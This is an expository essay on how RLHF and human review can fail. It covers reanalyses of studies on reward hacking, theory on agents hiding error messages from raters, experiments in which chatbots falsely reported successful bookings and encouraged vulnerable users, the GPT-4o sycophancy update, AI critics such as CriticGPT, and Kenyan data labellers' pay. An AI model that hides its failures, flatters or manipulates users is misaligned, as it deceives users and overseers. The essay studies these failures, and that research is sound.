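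Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2, whose input limit was too short for this, with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. The training reward rose, and accuracy rose with it from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence that the original result depends on the setup, but it covers only one of the three settings. A more accurate model can still be more persuasive when it is wrong, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often reviewers would miss the repaired model's remaining errors.

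Even so, people using the repaired model would probably end up with fewer errors. Suppose reviewers missed 46.7% of errors before training and 70.2% afterwards, as in the original study. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong, so reviewers would wrongly approve 24% of all answers (0.51 × 46.7%). After training, 28% are wrong, so they would wrongly approve 20% (0.28 × 70.2%). Training would increase the number of approved errors only if the miss rate after training exceeded 85%.

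Chandna and colleagues go too far in blaming the reward hacking entirely on the missing text. In a further run, they shortened the stories again and withheld them from the reward model, but kept the newer model and the new prompt. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they no longer saw the reward rise while accuracy fell. The newer model or the new prompt was enough to remove that pattern, even without the full story. Their definition of reward hacking also requires accuracy to fall, whereas Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that it fail to improve, which is compatible with accuracy near chance.

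Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. However, the reward for programming came from running tests, so the missing story did not affect it. Students with the same habit of writing a few simple tests would likely miss errors in programs rewarded for passing two simple tests.

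### The authors' reply

Wen's team defended both choices as realistic. They replied that truncation is common in popular training software, and that the leading labs can probably afford to train on long inputs but many other companies may not be able to. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check every answer against a long text. They also described the experiment as a model organism, a model that researchers build to study a problem, and called intention a matter of degree.

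The point about limited time fits this experiment poorly, though it is reasonable in general. A person with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The judgments behind the task-specific reward also came from an earlier study with no time limit. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in that study had other information to help them decide whether an argument was correct.

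Some companies may well truncate their inputs, but a developer who knew that this had made most questions unanswerable would presumably fix the inputs before training on them. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. The paper's appendix does omit the story from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the inputs listed for the model being trained, which received part of it. A reader could therefore hardly have discovered the problem from that list.

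The faults in training do not change the human measurements, which show that people missed more errors in the trained models' outputs in all three settings. But the reading results no longer support the paper's claim that this emerges from "standard, innocuous practices". They show what can happen when the reward depends on how an argument sounds and the model has little chance of being right. The programming result is better evidence for the original hypothesis, though it is based on ten students and a reward that only imitates human ratings.

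Other evidence comes from *Machine Bullshit* (2025), which reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a test about political neutrality, RLHF also increased weasel words by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. Chandna and colleagues doubt that the original experiment can show how strongly the incentive to mislead affects a model when a developer trains it on paid raters' judgments in the usual way, but they do not dispute that training on human approval creates this incentive.

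### Raters who see only part of the work

A missing story is an extreme example of a common problem. Someone who rates an AI agent often sees only a final message or a log, not all of what the agent did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF favours in that situation.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can suppress its error messages. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 to the user, a failure with a visible error message is worth −4, and not trying is worth 0. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user does not know that anything needs fixing. The user is better off with an agent that shows its errors, which is worth (6 − 4) / 2 = 1 on average, than with one that hides them, which is worth (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5.

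The rater sees only the log, which contains nothing about the installation if the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the rater thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely when the log doesn't mention the installation, such a log seems to be worth 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5. Hiding errors then appears to be worth (6 − 0.5) / 2 = 2.75 on average, far more than showing them, so RLHF favours hiding. This would reverse only if the rater thought a hidden failure was more than 80% likely whenever the log didn't mention the installation.

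Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when the agent earns a higher rating by making the rater overestimate the result more. The term does not imply that the agent intends to deceive anyone. Too much suspicion from the rater causes a different problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up something valuable to keep the rater from underestimating its work. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater assumes silence means the agent did nothing, the agent may learn to produce a long log the user does not want.

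Their main theorem shows that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that RLHF favours differs from the behaviour that is really best. The reasoning starts from an identity:

apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

Moving from the best behaviour to the best-looking behaviour raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the apparent value minus the true value increases. That difference can increase only if raters overestimate more or underestimate less.

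The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, observations that depend only on what really happened, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula given what they believe. It describes the form a failure must take, but not its size or frequency. The problem would disappear if raters knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge. In the example, an agent that always tries and always hides its errors leaves a silent log only after a failure. A rater who knew this would never mistake silence for a harmless skipped step. A developer could bring raters closer to that knowledge by auditing some silent logs in full and telling the raters what the audits found.

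Lang and colleagues tried another remedy in a small simulation, using learning software that accounted for what the rater could see and what the rater believed. The software learned the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. The method also needs a model of each rater's beliefs, which would be very hard to obtain for a real task. Using AI critics to help raters find errors is more practical.

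### When users do the rating

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid raters' feedback from users' feedback, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. A paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question and follows the developer's instructions. The developer can give the rater time to look things up, and can test the rater with gold labels or repeated items. Users judge answers to their own questions by whatever standard they like, and may want to hear that they are right. They also choose when to click, so the clicks can come from unusual users or moments.

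Users have the advantage as reviewers of knowing what they wanted, and they may eventually find out whether the advice worked, though they often rate it before then. The distinction between users and paid raters is also somewhat blurry, because the general reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment was trained on judgments from visitors to Chatbot Arena, who are closer to users.

User feedback gives companies a free and steady supply of training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model might learn from it, using other language models to play the users. They started with a version of Llama 3 that its developer had already trained for safety. In one scenario, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended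 to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. After training, the chatbot often told users that the booking had succeeded, much as Lang and colleagues' theory would predict.

In another scenario, users talked about temptations such as drug use, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background information and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice.

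Flattery is hard to detect when a model reserves it for the few users who reward it. Suppose 98% of users give good advice a thumbs-up 70% of the time and flattery 50% of the time, while the other 2% give good advice a thumbs-up 20% of the time and flattery 95% of the time. Giving everyone good advice earns an approval rate of 69.0%, flattering everyone earns 50.9%, and flattering only the 2% while giving the rest good advice earns 70.5%. The developer sees approval rise by 1.5 percentage points, and almost everyone who tries the model gets good advice.

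Williams and colleagues also found that the manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Filtering the training conversations with an AI judge helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. The simulated users were often more gullible than real ones, and their background information stated fairly plainly who was vulnerable, so the study shows that models can learn to target vulnerable users but not how common this would be. Carroll also co-wrote the critique of Wen and colleagues, and the critics accept that training on user feedback has already caused problems in real products.

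### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known example is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI rolled it out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27 the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

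The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier, shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, blames too much attention to short-term feedback.

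That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish a test that removed only the clicks. Changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations may also have contributed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the high-reward answers the model can already produce. Whether user feedback creates that condition depends on which answers users reward and how much weight the developer gives their clicks.

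Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Experts inside the company also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company released the update on the basis of the favourable results and later called this "the wrong call".

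The A/B test could not independently check the new reward, because it measured users' approval, which training had already used as one of its targets. If users preferred flattery, a more flattering model would score higher in both training and the test. In OpenAI's account, only the expert testers noticed a problem before release, but their unease was vague and the company had no rule for weighing it against the test results.

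The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a clearer internal warning. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but was overruled after A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Return visits are a worse reason to release a model than users liking its answers, since people may return to a chatbot that flatters them even when it gives them bad advice.

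OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let some users try new versions earlier. It also committed to blocking a release if testers' impressions suggest problems with, for example, deception or personality, even when A/B tests look good. This should reduce missed problems, but it will also delay some harmless updates if testers often feel uneasy about them. OpenAI has not published how often testers' unease is justified.

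## Code reviewers working with an AI critic

Some of OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but they did not identify the fault. An AI critic, a model that writes criticisms of another model's output, gives reviewers specific claims to check. The year before the update, OpenAI had built one called CriticGPT for the people who rate ChatGPT's code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes it as a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes lines that may be wrong and comments on each.

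An earlier OpenAI project gave people model-written criticisms of summaries. Leike, Wu and Yeh noted that evaluating summaries was too easy to reveal the limits of such help, because people need only about ten minutes for each one. Code reviewers in the CriticGPT study typically took about fifty minutes per answer.

### Training on planted bugs

Training a critic with RLHF requires raters to judge its criticisms, but they may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint about a program is true. OpenAI therefore had raters add subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI also asked raters to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. It did not strictly enforce this, but the bugs still became noticeably harder to find.

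The same rater then compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from the rater's own description. The rater recorded whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed other serious problems, or contained trivial complaints or invented bugs, and rated its overall quality. OpenAI then used the overall ratings to train CriticGPT. Raters agreed with each other more often than when they compared critiques of unaltered code, because they already knew one of the bugs. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

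### Catches and preferences

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with human reviewers from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and could run the code, but both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of the planted bugs. The paper charts the overall catch rates without stating the numbers. AI critics caught about 54% of the best-hidden planted bugs, the tenth on which a separate bug detector was most confidently wrong.

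For naturally occurring bugs, the main measure was whether a critique left out any clear and severe problem. People did much better on this with CriticGPT than without it. Unassisted reviewers missed problems mostly because they wrote fewer comments. Some also didn't know particular Python libraries, and some bugs were hard.

Neither set of bugs is a fair sample of ChatGPT's errors. A rater had already caught every natural bug, which favours human reviewers. The planted bugs resembled CriticGPT's training data, which favours CriticGPT. The critic had learned to omit kinds of error that were rare among planted bugs.

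Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred the models' critiques to people's more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On natural bugs the figure was 63%, and accounts differ on what it compares. The paper's abstract has model-written critiques beating human ones, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) has CriticGPT beating ChatGPT. Both are right, as a table in the paper's appendix makes clear:

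| Comparison on natural bugs | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4% |

The last row is the source of OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT's help outperform people without it 60% of the time. It measures which critique another rater preferred, not how many bugs anyone caught. CriticGPT alone did about as well against the unassisted person as the team did, so these preferences provide no evidence that adding a person improved the critique overall.

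McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of it not code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques scored "flawless" answers that low only 6% of the time.

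The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and the people judging those answers had just read arguments against them. Still, the critic helped raters find hundreds of errors that earlier raters had missed. About three in four of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

### More bugs found, more bugs invented

The more claims a critique makes, the more likely it is to include the real bug, and the more likely it is to include a trivial or invented one. CriticGPT's developers controlled this with a search method. The software makes the model begin a comment by quoting part of the code, generates four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the model quote another passage, and continues for four rounds, which yields 28 critiques. From these it picks the one with the highest value of

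reward score + m × number of quoted passages,

where m is a setting that developers choose. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five comments has a score of 0.4. If m is 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, and the short critique wins. If m is 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, and the long one wins. McAleese and colleagues used four settings, which produced between two and five comments on average.

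They did not know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. The answer depends on what a missed bug costs and on who has to read the false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer that can search a whole codebase and run programs, which CriticGPT could not do. They value a comment at

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

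If checking an AI critic's comment takes five minutes, a false alarm wastes another ten, and fixing the bug would save an hour, the comment is worth showing when it is more than 21% likely to be correct. If fixing the bug would save only ten minutes, the threshold rises to 75%. OpenAI accepted that its deployed reviewer would miss some bugs because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. For the automatic checks it uses in training, OpenAI tolerates more false alarms in order to catch as many mistakes as possible.

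Other ways of getting a critic to catch more errors can also produce more false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, a 2026 paper on how models judge code against its requirements, warns that more elaborate prompts can make a model criticise correct code more often. Developers can also run a critic several times and count every problem that any run reports. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) uses this method and reports a false-alarm rate with every catch rate. The false-alarm rate is worth reporting because a critic that flags 5% of correct programs in one run would flag about 40% of them in at least one of ten runs, if false alarms were independent between runs.

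### What the person contributed

In the CriticGPT study, critiques by reviewers working with CriticGPT were about as complete as CriticGPT's alone but contained fewer invented bugs. OpenAI filled in the review form with CriticGPT's comments, and the reviewer could keep, edit or delete them and write new ones. Reviewers often deleted comments but less often added any, which explains both results.

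Suppose 25% of an AI critic's comments describe invented bugs, and a reviewer deletes half of those and 5% of the rest. The invented share falls to about 15%. Checking a claim about a particular line is easier than searching a whole program, so even a reviewer who would not have found the bugs can improve the list. Reviewers working with the critic still reported more invented bugs than people working alone, and OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about an invented bug.

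McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers' judgment more directly. They gave people two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and asked them to pick the correct one within 20 minutes without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help people choose correctly. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution, without the search. But this was the only experiment in the study that measured whether critiques led people to the right verdict, and OpenAI did not test whether ChatGPT improved when its raters had critiques.

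Reviewers who mainly edit the critic's list will do well only if the critic is good at finding issues. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers reviewed programs with planted issues, some after reading a review by ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted issues. Developers who had read its reviews found barely any issues it hadn't listed, and they caught no more planted issues than developers who worked without one. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), summarising what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews helped developers find additional low-severity issues but no additional high-severity ones, and saved no time.

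Because the developers only edited the critic's list, they could not catch errors the critic had missed. Reviewing the code themselves first would add an independent search, but it would take more time.

### Fact-checking with an AI that is usually better

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked in *Human-AI Complementarity* what people can add when the AI is the better judge on average. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and treated labels from high-quality raters as correct. Their AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual online raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of several raters.

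The software ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. People improved the result despite being less accurate than the AI on average, because they judged only the sentences on which the AI was weak.

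Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off on the same data they used to measure the gain, so they may have slightly overestimated it. The figures also imply that about 125 of the AI's roughly 236 errors were on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. No person saw those sentences, so even perfect raters would have brought overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

In a second round, Jain and colleagues gave nine groups of raters different kinds of AI help with the low-confidence sentences and gave a tenth group no help. Showing raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that raised accuracy significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters with this help did better than raters without it when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse when the verdict was wrong.

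Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did significantly worse than raters without help. The gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Showing raters arguments for both verdicts neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because they ignored the long text.

With evidence-only help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that improvement probably came from practice, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, unassisted individuals scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% with unassisted raters. Showing these more practised raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. Their ratings still added to the AI's judgments, and added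 most when they worked without its help.

### Research after seeing the answer

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether more time and web access protect reviewers from following a wrong answer. The questions covered law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right 75% of the time, and told people that it was usually but not always right.

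In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then questioned the AI and answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from the AI. Those who first read AI-written arguments for both answers did better than the others when the AI was wrong, but not significantly better overall.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers read long answers by GPT-4 and researched them online for about 20 minutes per question. Half of them received the AI's suggestions for what to look up. This group scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help.

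After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A page that confirms one detail of a long answer can make the whole answer seem more reliable. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among freelancers who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

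Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen the AI's answers. Two others did very badly, and with only ten people the average is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that seeing the AI's answers pulled reviewers' accuracy towards the AI's, which helped weak researchers and held back strong ones.

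Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people who talked with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Those who did well may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This division of labour is sensible and much like DeepMind's, but it becomes less useful as models learn more of what people know.

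### An AI judge checked against physicians

If people add little to most verdicts, an organisation may want an AI to judge most outputs alone, but it should first compare the AI's verdicts with those of experts. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, did this at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, where 112 patients had asked an AI assistant about their surgery. Two physicians independently reviewed each of 1,285 exchanges and settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician if necessary. An AI judge then classified the same exchanges, using instructions that the researchers had refined on 132 made-up questions and did not change afterwards.

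The physicians found 357 responses inappropriate or incorrect, and the judge flagged 322 of them, a catch rate of 90.2%. It also flagged 50 of the 928 correct responses, a false-alarm rate of 5.4%. The paper lists the catch rate as specificity because it treats a correct response as the positive result.

About 87% of the judge's flags were right. If only 2% of responses were wrong, that share would fall to about 25% at the same catch and false-alarm rates. The physicians also counted failures to answer and unnecessary emergency referrals as wrong, along with incorrect medical advice, so the catch rate for subtle and dangerous advice could be lower than 90%. Collaco and colleagues propose using the judge to help with monitoring and keeping physicians for uncertain or safety-sensitive exchanges.

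### When critic and author share blind spots

The Mayo Clinic's assistant and its judge were the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the judge caught most errors. One objection to AI critics is that a model will overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. But this judge had detailed grading instructions and its own store of approved clinical guidance, so it could recognise an error that arose because the assistant had failed to retrieve the right information. It would have less of an advantage where no guidance applied and both had to rely on what the model had learned in training.

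CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same model, yet CriticGPT found errors in ChatGPT answers that had been rated "flawless". Two models can therefore share an origin without missing all the same errors. CriticGPT's results on planted bugs are weak evidence on this question because people, not ChatGPT, made those mistakes.

OpenAI's later code reviewer is a better test because it is the same model as Codex, the agent that writes much of the code it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The reviewer also caught a smaller share of the known bugs in Codex's code. Shared blind spots could explain this, though AI-written code may also differ in other ways. OpenAI concluded that the reviewer was similarly effective on both.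 But the known bugs were ones that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had confirmed, so the test left out any bug the earlier reviewer had missed.

Using a different model as critic should help somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, were more likely to make the same mistakes. More accurate models were also more likely to share mistakes, which suggests that improving accuracy alone will not solve the problem. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options, random mistakes would match only a third of the time.

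Agreement between two models cannot prove that an output is correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found that mixing model families made errors less correlated but did not remove their shared blind spot. People may make more varied mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study of software tests in which errors in AI-written checks clustered together, while errors in checks written by people were widely spread. It also notes that none of the studies it reviewed had directly measured the errors an AI author and an AI reviewer share when they have no outside source to check against.

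People can look for such blind spots without reading every output. In *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), experts studied how AI judges handled 100 faulty programs in COBOL, an old business programming language. The judges had particular trouble with faults that depended on several lines far apart in the code. The researchers added hints about what the judges repeatedly missed to their instructions.

People can also correct an AI judge's overall score by checking a random sample of the outputs it rated. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) develops a statistical method for doing this. Suppose the judge approves 90% of 10,000 outputs, and experts check 500 of them at random. If the judge approved 91% of that sample but the experts approve only 85%, the judge's approval rate is about 6 points too high, and a better estimate for all 10,000 is 84%. The sample includes outputs that the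 judge approved with high confidence, which DeepMind's method would never send to a person. The paper recommends collecting more expert ratings for the kinds of judgment where the AI's ratings are hardest to predict.

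## Outsourced data labellers in Kenya

Outsourcing firms and online platforms hire many of the people who label data for AI companies, and these workers may never learn who the client is. Kenya has many such workers, and journalists, lawsuits and an Oxford research project have exposed parts of the chain of contracts between them and the AI companies.

### From OpenAI to a labeller at Sama

In late 2021, OpenAI wanted labelled examples of toxic text to train a system to detect such text and help keep it out of ChatGPT. It signed contracts worth about $200,000 with Sama, a data-labelling firm based in San Francisco with a large office in Nairobi. About three dozen Sama employees read descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech and labelled each passage by type. Billy Perrigo revealed the arrangement in TIME magazine in January 2023.

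| Link in the chain | Money per hour of labelling | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid Sama $12.50 | What to label, and the price it offered |
| Sama | Received $12.50 | Wages, targets, shifts and counselling |
| Labeller | Took home $1.32 to $2 (TIME) or $1.46 to $3.74 (Sama) | The label on each passage |

Labellers took home 11% to 16% of the $12.50 hourly rate OpenAI paid Sama, according to TIME's figures, or 12% to 30% according to Sama's. The rest included the labellers' taxes and, Sama said, the cost of its buildings, team leaders and quality analysts, so it was not all profit.

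Employees told TIME that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, which leaves two to four minutes for each. Sama said the number was 70, or nearly eight minutes each. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support.

Sama ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, after a separate project in which it had collected images for OpenAI, some of them illegal in the United States. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication. Most of the text labellers moved to other projects and lost the bonus of about $70 a month they had received for working with explicit material, and some lost their jobs.

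### Pay and contracts at Sama in 2025

Fairwork (2025), a research project at the University of Oxford, assessed Sama's offices in Kenya and Uganda and gave the company 3 points out of 10. In August 2025 Sama had raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings ($238), or about $1.22 an hour for a 45-hour week.

Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays on time and above the legal minimum, which depends on the occupation. The minimum for a general labourer in Nairobi was about 16,100 shillings a month, roughly half of Sama's lowest salary, but some office jobs have a much higher minimum. According to TIME, the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour when junior labellers on the OpenAI project were taking home $1.32.

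Sama also says it sets its salaries with the Anker method, a common way of calculating a living wage. Fairwork found that Sama's version leaves out the cost of feeding dependants. Food is usually the largest expense in a poor household, so a labeller with children could earn Sama's "living wage" and still run short of money. Workers in both countries told Fairwork they lived hand to mouth, and some relied on loans.

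Workers said they were sometimes not paid for time spent redoing rejected tasks, attending meetings and even taking part in wellness sessions. When Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its overtime policy to count such time as work, and Fairwork accepted the change as enough to award the point for minimum pay. It is too early to know whether every labeller is now paid for this time.

In October 2025, Sama had no permanent contracts for these workers, even those who had been there for years. It now matches the length of a contract to the client's project, which gives more security than the short rolling contracts it used before. But when the project ends, the worker may go "on the bench", waiting without wages or benefits for a new contract that may never come. Workers said that fear of the bench made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. This fear could also raise Sama's new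 automated targets, which are based on the team's average output, if it makes people work through their breaks.

The interviews are weaker evidence than the pay figures. Sama took part in the assessment but would not let Fairwork visit its sites or survey all its staff. Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other contacts and a public call on social media, so people with complaints were probably more likely to come forward. The interviews reveal problems at Sama, but not how many of its more than 3,000 Kenyan workers have them.

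Sama's score had been 5 out of 10 in 2023, but the drop doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork gave points for promises in 2023, but in 2025 it required evidence that Sama had kept them, and it could not confirm 7 of the 24. It also found that some conditions had improved. Sama made or promised 22 further changes during the second assessment, including safeguards to stop managers from holding workers' complaints against them when contracts come up for renewal.

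### Piecework through a platform

Sama employees receive a monthly salary, but platforms usually pay by the task, so workers earn less when work is slow or tasks take longer than expected. Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan who has labelled images since 2018, described platform work to the news agency AFP. Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025) includes the interview and reports pay of about one US cent for tasks on the platform Remotasks that can take several hours. Kanyugi said labellers sometimes received nothing.

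Remotasks belongs to the American company Scale AI, which told AFP that its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. The minimum for a labourer in Nairobi is about 60 US cents an hour, so a one-cent task would have to take no more than a minute to meet it. Either the tasks that took hours were exceptions, or Scale's statement is not true for all of its workers. Payment records could settle this, but neither side has published any. The account may also describe earlier years, since the news site Rest of World reported that Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024.

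### The client's power over the supplier

Suppliers formally set wages and shifts, but SOMO, a Dutch research organisation that studies multinational companies, argues that their clients largely determine them. SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026) uses public sources, not the contracts, to link at least 30 suppliers of data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 to Amazon.

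The suppliers often depend on very few clients. SOMO found cases in which one client provided between 14% and 48% of a supplier's revenue, while each large technology company used several suppliers and could shop around. In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, an Australian supplier that got about 30% of its revenue from Google. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 employees. SOMO does not know how many freelance labellers lost work.

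Google left a year after American workers on its project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. SOMO presents the two events together, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the raise caused Google to leave, and Google said it wanted to be more efficient. Suppliers' dependence on major clients is well documented, partly because the suppliers admit it. Telus, another large supplier, lists the loss of major contracts as a business risk that could lead clients to push for lower prices.

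Two weeks after SOMO published, Sama announced layoffs in Nairobi because it had lost its contract with Meta. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports that Sama tried to keep the work and failed. If Sama still had about 3,000 workers in Kenya, it was laying off more than a third of them. Kenyan law requires employers to pay redundant workers severance of at least 15 days' wages for each completed year of service. Sama pays no severance when a fixed-term employment contract expires, so a worker whose contract expired a week before the announcement would have been worse off than a colleague whose contract still had months to run.

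SOMO could not show how much of a client's money reaches the labeller, because contract prices are secret. The OpenAI contract is a rare case where the price is known, at $12.50 an hour. Doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay on that project, from $1.32 to $2.64 an hour, would have raised the price by about 11%, before any extra tax. OpenAI could easily have afforded this on a $200,000 project. Sama could also have paid for the raise out of its own share, but its costs are unknown, so it is unclear whether it would still have made a profit.

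Companies check their suppliers, but not always for working conditions. Amazon's cloud service recommends labelling firms to its customers. It checks these firms on points including cybersecurity and whether staff sign non-disclosure agreements, but SOMO found no indication that it checks labour conditions. Amazon told SOMO that it works with suppliers to strengthen protections for workers. Microsoft has assessed its AI supply chain and identified low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions as risks.

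### Non-disclosure agreements

Labellers often have to promise not to talk about their work, and many do not know who the client is. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that platforms commonly describe a project only by a nickname. Under Appen's terms, workers must not discuss confidential information in outside groups. Dias also cites an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that Appen workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret unit of the US military.

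Clients have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. A labeller may see unreleased products or other people's private material, such as videos that customers record with Meta's camera glasses. But a worker who does not know the client cannot complain to it or refuse to work for it. Secrecy also hides bad checking. Some Brazilians who fact-checked posts for Meta through Appen, with about 90 seconds per post, were asking ChatGPT for the answers, and Dias learned this only by joining workers' own groups.

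### Psychological harm

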